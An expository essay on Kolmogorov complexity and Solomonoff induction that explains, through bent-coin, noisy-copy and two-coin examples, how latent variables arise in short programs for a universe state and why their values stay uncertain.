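# Hidden variables in shortest descriptions: the Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction views

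## What are a hidden variable and a shortest description?

A hidden variable, or latent variable, is a quantity that a model uses to account for data but that is not itself part of the data. Statisticians usually put such quantities into their models by hand. Algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, suggests another source for them. The universe state is a complete description of the world, or of a toy world, written as a finite string of bits. A short program that prints this string will usually work with quantities that don't appear in the output, and on the compression view these quantities are the hidden variables. Several programs of nearly equal length can print the same universe state while giving these quantities different values, so a person who knew every bit of the state could still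 be unsure of the hidden variables' values.

### The bias of a coin and the temperature of a gas

Someone flips a bent coin 1,000 times and records the results. The coin's bias, its long-run chance of landing heads, appears nowhere in the record. Yet almost any sensible model of the record contains the bias, because it explains why the flips carry information about one another. After 900 heads in 1,000 flips, anyone would bet on heads for the next flip. A person who already knew that the bias was 0.9 would make the same bet and would learn nothing more about the next flip from the record. Statisticians say that the flips are independent given the bias. *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences* (Bollen, 2002) calls this condition local independence and counts it among the most common definitions of a latent variable.

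The record of flips narrows down the bias but doesn't determine it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider a person who starts out considering all biases from 0 to 1 equally likely and then flips the coin 1,000 times. Her uncertainty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of flips, so her estimate is good to within about 0.03. If 500 of the flips came up heads, a bias of 0.49 or 0.51 fits the record nearly as well as 0.50 does. More flips would reduce the uncertainty, but no finite number would eliminate it.

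Temperature plays the same role in a gas. Wentworth and Lorell consider a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Any mid-sized chunk of the gas gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and all the chunks give nearly the same estimate. Once the temperature is known, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are approximately independent. A full list of the molecules' positions and velocities would not include the temperature.

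"Temperature" can refer to two things here. One is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, which can be computed from that list. The other is the model parameter that sets how widely the velocities are spread, which the list determines only to a relative error of about one over the square root of the number of molecules. For 10^22 molecules, somewhat less than half a litre of air, that is around one part in a hundred billion. The error is negligible in practice, but the data still don't determine this parameter exactly, just as they don't determine the bias of the coin exactly.

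Both quantities differ from a measurement that is merely missing. If no one saw how the coin landed on flip 700, a fuller record would include that result as another entry like the rest, but no record of flips, however full, would have an entry for the coin's bias.

Statisticians do not always distinguish the two. Bollen proposes calling a variable latent whenever the given sample has no values for it, so temperature was latent until there were accurate thermometers. (He treats their remaining error as negligible.) He chooses this broad definition because defining latent variables as unmeasurable in principle would mean claiming to know what future instruments can do. The compression view does not require such a prediction, because it assumes the data are complete. The universe state already includes the height of the mercury in every thermometer, and a model still uses temperature to account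 for those heights. A definition that Bollen takes from the psychometrician Peter Bentler is closer to the sense needed here. Bentler counts a variable in a system of linear equations as latent if the equations cannot be rearranged to express it in terms of the observed variables alone.

The statistician Brian Everitt, in a 1984 passage that appears in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), complained that the term "latent variable" suggests an existing quantity that only awaits a good method of measurement. In his view, latent variables are no more than "what has been specified in the model", though he allowed that scientists may find them very useful as stand-ins for the terms of a theory. The definition at the start of this section describes only how a model uses the quantity, so a person can accept it with or without sharing Everitt's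 doubts.

### Programs and K(x)

In the coin and gas examples, a person supplied the model. To talk about the hidden variables in a *shortest* description, we need a definition of description broad enough to cover any model that anyone could write down, and computer programs provide one. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) gives the standard definitions.

A string is a finite sequence of 0s and 1s. A universal machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, with no limit on memory or running time. It can be pictured, without much harm, as an ordinary programming language such as LISP or Java. The programs must be self-delimiting, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where a program ends without a separate end marker. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have this property, so 0111100 can be split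 only as 0, 111, 10, 0. Self-delimiting descriptions are slightly longer than plain ones because they must in effect encode their own length. The simple code that Grünwald and Vitányi use takes n + 2 log n + 1 bits for a string of n bits (all logarithms here are to base 2).

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x on a fixed universal machine and then halts. The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest such program that prints y when given x as input. If y is x written backwards, K(y|x) is a small constant, however long or complex x is. If y is a sequence of coin flips independent of x, K(y|x) is about the same as K(y).

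The program "print 0, 1,000 times" produces a string of 1,000 zeros. It has a fixed part, the loop, and a variable part, the number 1,000, which takes about 18 bits in self-delimiting form. A string of a million zeros needs the same loop and a number of about 30 bits, so making the string a thousand times longer adds only about 12 bits to the program.

Now let the random string come from 1,000 flips of a fair coin. The program "print the following", with the string attached, always produces it and takes around 1,020 bits plus the instruction itself. Few strings have a much shorter program. There are 2^1000 strings of this length and at most 2^m self-delimiting programs of m bits or fewer, so at most a fraction 2^(m−1000) of the strings have complexity of m or less. Fewer than one in 1,000 have a program of 990 bits or less, and fewer than one in a million have one of 980 bits or less. The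 shortest description of a typical string of coin flips is therefore roughly the string itself, and a model would save nothing, so K(x) includes noise as information along with everything else.

For a pair of strings the complexities add up, and this is the chain rule:

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x), up to a term that grows only with the logarithm of the complexities.

One direction is easy to prove. A shortest program for x can be followed by a shortest program for y given x. Both are self-delimiting, so the machine can tell where the first ends, and the pair has a description no longer than the sum of the two lengths plus a constant. The hard direction is proving that no program for the pair is shorter than that sum by more than the small error term. Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin first proved this, for programs that need not be self-delimiting.

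The error shrinks to a constant if y's program receives x*, the shortest program for x, instead of x itself. This is because x* carries slightly more information than x, since running x* produces x and the length of x* is K(x). The order of the two strings does not matter, so K(x) + K(y|x) and K(y) + K(x|y) agree to the same precision. When x is a value of a hidden variable and y is the data, the rule splits the length of the shortest description of both into the length needed for the value and the length needed for the data once the value is known.

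These definitions depend on the choice of machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much that choice can change the length of the shortest description. Suppose that a LISP program of c bits translates Java programs into LISP. Then any Java program for x gives a LISP program for x that is at most c bits longer, plus any bits needed to mark where the translator ends. A translator in the other direction gives the reverse bound. So for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c, which depends on the machines but not on the string, such that K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c for every x. Because the theorem is only about lengths, it doesn't establish whether the shortest programs in two languages contain the same hidden variables. According to the essay *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, the theory of description length typically treats programs as black boxes.

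There is also no program that computes K(x) for every x. Nohre gives a short proof in the online notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015). Suppose a program P could do it. We could then build a larger program V that contains P. V goes through all strings in order of length, uses P to find the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds the length of V itself. But no program of V's length or shorter can print that string, so P cannot exist.

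One can approach K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one so far that has halted with output x. This length eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to determine when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may yet halt and print x. An ordinary file compressor also gives an upper bound on K(x), but the bound is not guaranteed to be close. The shortest description of a universe state is well defined, but in general nobody could prove they had found it.

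### Code lengths as probabilities

Description lengths and probabilities are nearly interchangeable. We can convert probabilities to lengths by giving an outcome of probability p a codeword of about −log p bits. The Shannon–Fano code does this for any list of probabilities, with rounding adding less than one bit per outcome. For example, four symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 get codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, such as 0, 10, 110 and 111.

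The bent coin is a more useful example. If its bias is 0.9, each head should take −log 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, and each tail −log 0.1, or about 3.32 bits. A codeword can't be a fraction of a bit long, but if one codeword stands for the whole record, the rounding happens only once. A record of 900 heads and 100 tails then takes about 470 bits, less than half its literal length. To decode it, a program needs the number 0.9 or something close to it, which is not in the record. This number is a hidden variable, and the short description includes it because it saves more bits than it takes to state.

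The route from lengths back to probabilities goes through Kraft's inequality. For any self-delimiting code with codewords of lengths l1, l2, and so on,

2^(−l1) + 2^(−l2) + … ≤ 1.

We can see why by feeding the machine tosses of a fair coin. The chance that the tosses begin with a particular codeword of length l is 2^(−l). Since no codeword is the beginning of another, a run of tosses can begin with at most one codeword, so these chances cannot add up to more than 1. We can therefore treat 2^(−l) as the probability of a codeword of length l. If the sum is less than 1, the remainder is the chance that the tosses never spell out a codeword. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a self-delimiting code whose codewords have those lengths.

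Each additional bit of length therefore halves the probability. Grünwald and Vitányi caution that this correspondence is formal. A code designed for one distribution still works when the outcomes follow another, but it is less efficient on average. Similarly, giving an l-bit program a probability of 2^(−l) does not imply that programs are actually chosen by coin tosses.

### Solomonoff induction and the coding theorem

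Three people arrived at the idea of program length independently. Ray Solomonoff wanted a general method of prediction. He circulated a report in 1960 and published "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference" in 1964. Andrey Kolmogorov, who published in 1965, wanted to measure the information in an individual object. He remarked, in a passage quoted by Grünwald and Vitányi, that the probabilistic measure of information suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but one would hardly know how to apply it to a novel. Gregory Chaitin's paper followed in 1969. Kolmogorov acknowledged Solomonoff's priority once he learned of his work, but the complexity measure is still named after Kolmogorov. The self-delimiting version, which makes Kraft's inequality apply to programs, owes most to Levin's work in 1974.

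*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents Solomonoff's method as Bayesian reasoning with a particular choice of starting probabilities. Each program of length l gets a weight of 2^(−l), called its Solomonoff weight. When data come in, one discards the programs whose output conflicts with the data. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next bit is a 1. Rathmanner and Hutter think this reconciles Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that agrees with the observations with William of Ockham's advice to keep the simplest. Solomonoff induction keeps every theory that fits the data and gives the simpler ones more weight.

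Suppose only two programs reproduce the data so far, one of 100 bits and one of 103, and they disagree about the next bit. The shorter one has 2^3 = 8 times the weight of the longer, so its prediction gets probability 8/9 and the other gets 1/9. Eight programs of 103 bits that all made the same prediction would together have the same weight as the 100-bit program. Bayes' rule doesn't change the ratio of weights between two programs that both print the data exactly, so that ratio depends only on their lengths, however much data they have matched.

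A universe state is a finite string with nothing after it, and to fit the data is then to print the whole state and halt. Infinitely many programs do this for any given state x, if only because one can pad a program with useless instructions. Their total weight is the probability that Solomonoff's method gives to x, and one might expect the crowd of longer programs to swamp the shortest. The coding theorem rules this out:

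the sum of 2^(−l(p)) over all programs p that print x equals 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor that does not depend on x.

The total cannot be smaller than 2^(−K(x)), since the shortest program alone contributes that much. The upper bound follows from a general theorem about probability assignments that Grünwald and Vitányi state. If the values of an assignment f sum to at most 1 and a machine can approximate f from below, then f(x) is at most a constant times 2^(−K(x)), where the constant depends on how complex f is. The idea is that a short program that contains a description of f can give each x a codeword of about −log f(x) bits, so K(x) cannot be much more than that.

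The total weight of the programs that print x is an assignment of this kind. By Kraft's inequality, its sum over all x is at most 1. A machine can approach each value from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−l) whenever a program of length l halts with output x. This procedure for approximating f is short and fixed, so the constant is small and fixed too.

The length of the shortest program that prints a universe state and the combined weight of all the programs that print it therefore give that state the same score, to within a fixed number of bits. The theorem bounds the total weight but does not restrict how that weight is divided among programs that print the same state but work in different ways.

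## How does a short program for a universe state come to contain hidden variables?

We first write the universe state as a string x, then look for a short program that prints x and halts. Finally, we list the quantities that the machine uses along the way but never prints.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, describe a machine with a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape, and a work tape for intermediate calculations. The program goes on the input tape, and the machine prints the universe state on the output tape. A number that stays on the work tape is not part of the state, even if the machine uses it to compute every bit it prints.

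Much of the work tape holds bookkeeping, such as loop counters. A quantity is more interesting when many separate parts of the output depend on it. The program is shorter because it specifies such a quantity once and uses it many times.

The short description of the bent coin's record contains three kinds of unprinted quantity. The bias of 0.9 is a stated parameter, because its digits are part of the program. The codebook, which gives each possible record its codeword, is an intermediate result. The machine computes it from the bias, so only the instructions for computing it add to the program's length. The codeword, about 470 bits long, consists of noise bits, which pick out this record from the others a coin with that bias could have produced.

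Stated parameters and intermediate results are the candidates for hidden variables. Noise bits don't appear in the output either, but they aren't candidates because they only specify the details of one record. Structure and noise are not always this easy to separate.

### Ten noisy copies of a missing original

The saving is easy to count in a slightly richer toy world, whose state consists of ten strings of 1,000 bits each. All ten are noisy copies of a 1,000-bit original that was generated by fair coin flips and does not itself appear in this world. Each bit of each copy has a 0.1 chance of differing from the corresponding bit of the original.

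Any one copy looks like 1,000 fair coin tosses, because random changes to a random string leave it random. A program that encodes the 10 copies separately therefore needs about 10,000 bits. A shorter program encodes the original in about 1,000 bits and then lists the flipped positions in each copy. Flipped positions are as rare as tails were in the bent coin's record, so the list takes about 0.469 bits per position, as that record did, or 469 bits per copy. The total is about 1,000 + 10 × 469 = 5,690 bits, plus a small fixed number for the instructions.

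This is a two-part description. The first part specifies a value of the latent variable, here the original, and the second part uses that value to specify the data. The compressed lists of flips are the noise bits.

The figure of 0.469 is the entropy of a single flip, the average number of bits the best code needs for it. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, restate a standard theorem that relates entropy to Kolmogorov complexity. For a string of n independent symbols from an alphabet of size A, the expected complexity, given n, is at least n times the entropy of one symbol, and exceeds that by at most A log n plus a constant. For the flips in one copy, the expected complexity is therefore at least 469 bits and at most about 489 bits plus the constant.

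A program could also omit the original and use the first copy as a template. Two copies disagree wherever exactly one of them has a flip, which happens at 18% of positions, so describing each further copy by its differences from the first takes about 680 bits. The table compares the three methods in bits.

| Copies in the world | Each copy separately | First copy, then differences from it | Original, then flips |
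|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,469 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,680 | 1,938 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 2,360 | 2,407 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 3,040 | 2,876 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,120 | 5,690 |

With two or three copies, the template gives the shortest description of any of these methods, even though those copies also have a common source. With four or more copies, stating the original takes fewer bits. So whether a short description contains a hidden variable depends partly on whether there is enough data for the variable to save more bits than it takes to state.

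*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* uses the same form in general, with one shared string and a separate string for each observation. Together, these strings make up a near-shortest description. The shared string may not exactly match the original, because ten copies don't fully determine the original.

The program states the original as a parameter here only because the original is random. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who are each asked for a 1,000-bit string and who both write 1100100100001111110…, the binary digits of pi. Someone who didn't recognize the digits would think the two must have communicated. If the original in the toy world were the first 1,000 binary digits of pi, a short program would compute it as an intermediate result instead of stating it. The whole state would then take about 4,690 bits plus a short routine for pi. Each copy would compress to 469 bits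 plus that routine even on its own, so describing the copies together would save almost nothing.

### The algorithmic Markov condition

Statisticians usually look for a common cause by sampling the same variables many times. A universe state is a single string, so it can't be sampled repeatedly. Janzing and Schölkopf developed their theory for cases like this, where the only evidence is the similarity between individual objects.

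They measure the similarity of two strings by the number of bits that describing them together saves, K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), which they call the algorithmic mutual information. For two of the noisy copies, it is about 2,000 − 1,680 = 320 bits. If it is well above zero, they infer that one object influenced the other or that something else influenced both. This inference requires the shared pattern to be complex as well as long, as the example of pi shows.

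The algorithmic Markov condition extends the idea to any number of strings. Draw an arrow from each string to every string that it directly influences, and suppose that the arrows never form a loop. The condition is that, given the shortest description of a string's direct causes, the strings that it does not influence carry no further information about it. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that this is equivalent to an equation between code lengths:

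K(x1, …, xn) = K(x1 | causes of x1) + … + K(xn | causes of xn), up to a constant,

where the causes enter through their shortest joint description. In the toy world, the original has no causes, and it is the only direct cause of each copy. The right-hand side is then 1,000 + 10 × 469, the length of the two-part description.

The constant in the equation can grow with the number of strings, so the condition is informative about a few long strings but not about many short ones, such as a coin record treated as 1,000 one-bit strings. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore cut the record into two long blocks. The coin is the common cause of both blocks, and once its bias is known, neither block helps to compress the other.

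The condition follows from a simple model of causation in which a short program computes each string from its direct causes and a noise input, and the noise inputs share no information with one another. The noisy-copies program has this form. But the model is an assumption about how the strings came about, and compression alone can't establish it. A shortest program might compute its quantities in an order unrelated to the history of the world it describes.

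A hidden cause can also shorten the description of the mechanisms that produce the data. In Janzing and Schölkopf's example, two devices each emit a noisy version of the same random n-bit string c. Because c never changes, the outputs are statistically independent, so someone who knows both devices' probability distributions learns nothing about one output from the other. Yet a full description of either distribution has to specify c, which takes about n bits, so describing the two separately takes about 2n. If a hidden variable whose value is always c feeds both devices, c has to be specified only once. Each device is then described by a fixed rule for making errors, whose length doesn't grow with n, and the total falls to about n bits.

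These are complexities of probability distributions, whereas the 10,000 and 5,690 bits in the toy world were lengths of descriptions of data. Janzing and Schölkopf treat the saving as a hint that the hidden cause is the better causal hypothesis. They have some reservations about the complexity of a "true" distribution, because a coin's bias could be an uncomputable number.

### Mechanisms that a program stores once

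Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, consider data from several environments that may share a mechanism, such as health surveys from different countries. One of their examples is the rule that things fall with an acceleration of 9.8 m/s². A model of falling apples in Europe and falling iron balls in Asia can store this rule once and apply it to both. Gravity differs slightly from place to place, so a second rule would fit the data better. The shortest description includes the second rule only if the better fit saves more bits than the rule takes.

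They calculate how many bits such choices take for restricted classes of programs. Suppose there are ten environments and 18 possible mechanisms. Choosing a mechanism separately for each environment takes 10 × log₂ 18, or about 42 bits. If only two mechanisms are in use, the program can list those two and then specify which one applies in each environment. By their formula, this takes about 18 bits.

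In one experiment, they generated artificial data for ten environments, with ten samples in each, using two, four or seven mechanisms. The model that fitted the data best tended to have the true number of mechanisms, or sometimes more. The model that minimised the combined length of the model and the data tended to be simpler. When they increased the number of samples per environment in the seven-mechanism case, the model selected by combined length tended to have more mechanisms. As in the toy world, with more data, describing more of the hidden mechanisms made the total description shorter.

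The experiment is fairly small and uses synthetic data and a class of models that the experimenters chose. Wendong and colleagues don't claim that their method recovers true causes, and they call the ground truth ill-defined in their setting. They suggest that training a large language model may have a similar effect, but leave open whether such models store and reuse mechanisms in this way.

### How a deterministic program can express chance

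Chance produced the flips in the toy world, but the program that prints the copies is deterministic. The same mismatch arises with probabilistic hypotheses in general. The hypothesis that a coin has a bias of 0.9, for example, assigns a probability to every possible record, while a deterministic program with a fixed input prints only one. Solomonoff induction therefore seems to come in two versions, one that weighs programs that print the data and one that weighs hypotheses that make the data probable.

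The two versions agree because a program can consist of instructions followed by bits for them to operate on. Suppose the instructions copy the remaining input to the output. Then the only remaining input that produces a given n-bit record is the record itself. That input is n bits long, so its weight is 2^(−n), which is also the probability that a fair coin produces the record. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, compares this copying machine with one that prints zeros whatever its input. The second machine gives a string of n zeros a probability of 1, while the copying machine gives it 2^(−n).

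For a bent coin, the instructions can treat the rest of the input as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, numbers below 0.9 stand for heads on the first flip and the rest stand for tails. The machine then divides each interval in the same ratio for the next flip. Two heads correspond to the numbers below 0.81, a head and then a tail to those from 0.81 to 0.9, a tail and then a head to those from 0.9 to 0.99, and two tails to the rest. If the digits come from tosses of a fair coin, the number falls below 0.81 with probability 0.81, which is the probability the hypothesis gives to two heads.

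The machine is deterministic and reads noise bits as further input. The probability of a record is the fraction of possible noise strings that lead to it.

Wood and colleagues turn this into a proof. On the universal machines they consider, every program that prints anything consists of a self-delimiting code for some machine T, followed by input for T. Let M(x) be the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, and let P_T(x) be the probability that T's output begins with x when its input comes from fair coin tosses. Grouping the programs by their first part gives

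M(x) = the sum, over all codes for machines T, of 2^(−length of the code) × P_T(x).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of chance hypotheses. The average includes every probability assignment that a machine can approximate from below, since each is the P_T of some machine.

For the other direction, they start with a weighted average of this kind and build a universal machine that reproduces it. They write each weight as a sum of powers of 1/2 and give that weight's hypothesis one codeword for each power. A hypothesis with weight 3/8, for example, could get one codeword of 2 bits and another of 3 bits, since 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

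The deterministic and probabilistic constructions thus yield exactly the same class of priors, apart from the probability of the empty string. Earlier proofs had shown agreement only up to constant factors. Every machine has a matching weighting, and every weighting has a matching machine, but a given machine doesn't match every weighting. These machines may print forever, but the same grouping works for programs that print a finite universe state and halt.

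Keeping only one term of the sum gives a lower bound, which *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states as M(x) ≥ 2^(−length of the code for T) × P_T(x). Solomonoff's method therefore gives x a code length that exceeds the one under any single chance hypothesis by at most the number of bits needed to state that hypothesis. For the bent coin's record, the method's code length is at most about 470 bits plus the length of the code for a coin with a bias of 0.9.

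Probability theory can also introduce hidden variables without using program length. Young builds on Bruno de Finetti's 1931 theorem. If the probability of an infinite sequence of observations doesn't depend on their order, the theorem says the observations are independent and follow the same distribution once some latent variable is known. A coin's bias is the standard example of such a variable. But the theorem applies to a probability distribution over infinite sequences, and a universe state is a single finite string. To apply it, one would first have to choose a distribution and decide which parts of the state count as interchangeable observations.

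### Reading a variable off a program

K(x) depends only on what programs print and how long they are. One might object that a program's internal workings are therefore arbitrary, and that we have no reason to treat the quantities in them as variables of anything.

A near-shortest program can't contain a large incompressible quantity that it doesn't use. For example, 100 useless random bits make a program about 100 bits longer than it needs to be, which lowers its Solomonoff weight by a factor of about 2^100. But running time doesn't add to a program's length. With a few extra instructions, a program could fill its work tape with a trillion digits of pi that it never uses. So even quite short programs can produce intermediate results unrelated to their output.

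Quantities that do affect the output can also take different forms. Wendong and colleagues describe two models that compute the same function in two contexts. One stores a neural network for the first context and only a pointer to that network for the second. The other uses a single, more sophisticated network for both. Inputs and outputs don't distinguish the two models, though their programs may differ in length.

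The toy world has similar cases. A program of almost the same length could print the same ten copies by storing the original with its 0s and 1s swapped and using a flip rate of 0.9 instead of 0.1. Another program could store no original and encode each copy by predicting its bits from the copies before it. With ten copies, the encoded data would be a few bits shorter than with the original stated. This program would use running estimates of the original's bits, but it would never fix a single 1,000-bit value for the original.

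I think the objection is therefore partly right.

 

The phrase "the variable inside the program" has no definite meaning until we add a rule for reading the variable's value off a program. The rule takes any program that prints x and returns a value, or nothing if the program doesn't contain the variable.

The simplest rule fixes the program's format. For the toy world, it could admit only programs that begin with a self-delimiting code for a 1,000-bit string v, followed by the flip lists that turn v into the ten copies at a flip rate below one half, and take v as the value. This rule gives no value for the program that predicts each copy from the earlier ones, and it excludes the program with 0s and 1s exchanged. If the format doesn't restrict how the second part uses v, then by the chain rule the shortest program with value v is about K(v) + K(x|v) bits long.

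One could also read the value from a particular place on the work tape at a particular point in the computation. Wendong and colleagues allow only programs built from certain kinds of mechanism, and they derive causal claims from the conditional statements in the program their method selects. They emphasise that these claims are about the selected machine, not the distribution of the data. The essay *Condensation* presents Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which also starts from coding and aims to explain how to posit latent variables.

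Any rule we choose has to be short, and we have to fix it before looking at the program. A 1,000-bit rule could contain a key that turns the contents of a work tape into any 1,000-bit string we like. The value would then come from the rule, not the program.

Given a rule for reading a variable's value from a program, Solomonoff weights apply to values as well as programs. A value's weight is the sum of 2^(−l(p)) over all programs p that print x and give that value under the rule.

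## Why do the values stay uncertain when the whole state is known?

Once values have weights as well as programs, the argument that they stay uncertain needs only four premises:

1. The universe state does not contain the latent variable.
2. Several programs print the same state while giving the variable different values.
3. The Solomonoff weights of these programs, divided by their total, form a probability distribution over the values.
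4. In this distribution, a program that is c bits longer than another counts 2^(−c) times as much.

If the shortest programs for two values differ in length by only a bit or two, both values keep a substantial probability. Someone who has read the entire state has nothing left to observe that could change this. This conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise needs some qualification.

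### Quantities in the output and quantities in the program

Suppose a world consists of 400 trees, and its state lists their heights to the nearest centimetre. Anyone can compute the average height, 12.3 metres, from this list, although the list doesn't include it. If the rule for reading the variable is "average the heights that the program prints", every program that prints this state gives 12.3 metres, so no uncertainty remains about the variable's value.

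A short program for the list would probably use a typical height in another way. It would state a centre and a spread, then use the normal distribution they define to give each height a codeword, with the shortest codewords for heights near the centre. A program with its centre at 12.5 metres prints the same 400 heights as one with its centre at 12.3, but it is only about 2.9 bits longer, so it has about a seventh of the weight. "Mean height" is therefore ambiguous in the same way as "temperature" was for the gas. It can mean the average of the 400 heights or the program's centre, and the premise that the state doesn't contain the variable is true only of the centre.

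A fuller state can also remove a variable. The bent coin's record contained only heads and tails, but a complete description of a real coin would include its shape and the motion of every throw. A program could compute each landing from those and might not need a bias. The argument applies to whatever variables the short programs for a given state contain, which may differ from those a person with less data would use.

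### How different values can give the same output

The ten noisy copies from the earlier toy world illustrate the second premise. Each copy has its own list of flips relative to the 1,000-bit original, at a rate of 0.1. If five copies have a 0 at some position and five have a 1, the program must list five flips there whether the original bit is 0 or 1. The two versions of the program are equally long, so the whole state gives no reason to prefer either bit. On average, about 1.5 of the 1,000 positions have such a tie.

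Where the copies split six to four, an original that goes against the majority needs two extra flips. Each extra flip adds 3.17 bits, so the program is 6.3 bits longer than one that matches the majority and has 1/81 of its weight. About 11 positions in 1,000 have a split like this. The uncertainty across all positions totals about 2.7 bits, more than half of it from the ties. Two people who had all ten copies could reasonably disagree about only a bit or two of the original.

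Programs with different values always exist, because a program can state any wrong original and then list the flips needed to correct each copy. But these corrections may take so many bits that the wrong values have negligible weight. For example, if copying never introduced errors, all ten copies would be identical, and a program with one wrong bit in its original would have to list that position in all ten lists. At about 10 bits per list, this would add about 100 bits to the program and reduce its weight by a factor of about 2^100.

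The number of bits needed to state the value matters too. A short program can compute the first 1,000 binary digits of pi. If those digits are the original and the ten copies split evenly on one of them, an original with that digit changed fits the copies equally well. But the program for the altered version also has to specify which digit to change, which takes about 10 bits plus an instruction, so the true digits of pi get at least about a thousand times as much weight.

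### Excess length as improbability

These comparisons all follow one rule. Let v be a value of the latent variable and x the state, and suppose that a model gives probabilities to both. An ideal two-part description uses −log P(v) bits for the value and −log P(x|v) bits for the state given the value. The product of the two probabilities is P(v, x), the probability of the value and the state together. This also equals P(x) times P(v|x). Taking logarithms gives

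length of the description that states v = −log P(x) − log P(v|x).

The term −log P(x) is the ideal code length for the state alone and doesn't depend on v. The excess length is therefore −log P(v|x), the improbability of the stated value in bits. Stating a value that has probability 1/2 given the state adds one bit, and stating one with probability 1/1,000 adds about ten.

A simple example world has two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.2 and one that lands heads with probability 0.8. Someone picks a coin with equal probability, flips it three times and gets heads, heads, tails. The state of this world is just those three results, and the latent variable is which coin was picked.

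Naming either coin takes 1 bit. With the 0.8 coin, the results have probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, so encoding them takes 2.97 bits. With the 0.2 coin, their probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, and encoding them takes 4.97 bits. Since the coins were equally likely, the overall probability of the results is the average of the two, 0.08, and the ideal code takes 3.64 bits. (A codeword for one such world would need a whole number of bits, but a code for many of them at once can come close to these lengths per world.)

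| Description | Length in bits | Excess in bits | Probability of the named coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the 0.8 coin | 3.97 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Names the 0.2 coin | 5.97 | 2.32 | 0.2 |
| Names neither coin | 3.64 | 0 | – |

The excesses come from the unrounded lengths. They agree with Bayes' rule, which makes the 0.8 coin four times as probable as the other. The two coins therefore have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and −log 0.8 is 0.32 and −log 0.2 is 2.32.

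The average excess, weighted by each coin's probability, is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. This is the entropy of the choice of coin given these results, which measures the uncertainty that remains. Someone who names each coin at random with its own probability would exceed the ideal by this amount on average, while someone who always names the likelier coin would exceed it by only 0.32 bits.

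Three heads would have made the 0.8 coin 64 times as probable as the other coin, leaving only 0.11 bits of uncertainty. The average across all eight possible records, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.41 bits. This average is called the conditional entropy, and it describes the whole set-up, while the 0.72 bits describe only the world that came about.

### From ideal codes to programs

The coin example starts from a probability model, but Solomonoff weights satisfy the same identity. Let W(v) be the total weight of the programs that print x and give the value v, and let W be the sum of W(v) over all values. By Kraft's inequality, W is at most 1, so we can divide by it and set P(v|x) = W(v)/W. Then

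−log W(v) = −log W − log P(v|x),

with no error term.

The identity is exact only if W(v) counts every program with the value v. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* similarly weights any hypothesis by the probability that code sampled uniformly at random yields it. The usual weight is 2 to the power of minus the length of the hypothesis's shortest encoding. According to the essay, the change makes the main results simpler to prove.

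The two weightings can rank values differently. Suppose one value has a single program of 100 bits, and a rival has eight programs of 102 bits. The rival has a quarter of the first value's weight if we count only the shortest program for each, but twice its weight if we count all programs. So the premise that c extra bits multiply the weight by 2^(−c) holds for single programs, but for values only when no value has many more programs than another.

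The coding theorem still lets us replace each total with the length of a shortest program, with an error of some fixed number of bits. The excess length is then K(v|x*) by the chain rule, which is the number of bits needed to specify the value given the shortest program for the state. The error could easily be larger than the 2.32 bits in the coin example, so we can't use K(v|x*) to identify the coin. It is more useful for the noisy copies, where it rules out originals with hundreds of wrong bits.

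Small differences in length also depend on the language. If a language had a 1-bit name for the 0.2 coin and a 2-bit name for the 0.8 coin, the two descriptions would take 5.97 and 4.97 bits, and the probability of the 0.8 coin would fall from 0.8 to 2/3. In the example, names of equal length were justified because each coin was equally likely to be chosen. A universe state comes with no such information about how its latent values arose, so any arbitrariness in the choice of machine carries over to these probabilities.

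The mathematics also allows one to adopt the value in the shortest program without forming a distribution. But a tie among the noisy copies would then need an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, and a value whose program was half a bit longer would be ignored. The distribution keeps the information about these alternatives. Reading it as degrees of belief is a further step because, as Grünwald and Vitányi warned, the correspondence between lengths and probabilities is formal.

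### The shortest description may contain no value

The shortest description of the three flips encodes each result using its predicted probability, without specifying which coin was flipped. Before the first flip, the coins are equally probable, so heads has probability 0.5 and takes 1 bit. Getting heads raises the probability of the 0.8 coin to 0.8. A second head then has probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and takes 0.556 bits. After two heads, the 0.8 coin has probability 0.94, so tails has a probability of only about 0.235 and takes 2.087 bits. The total is 3.64 bits, the ideal length.

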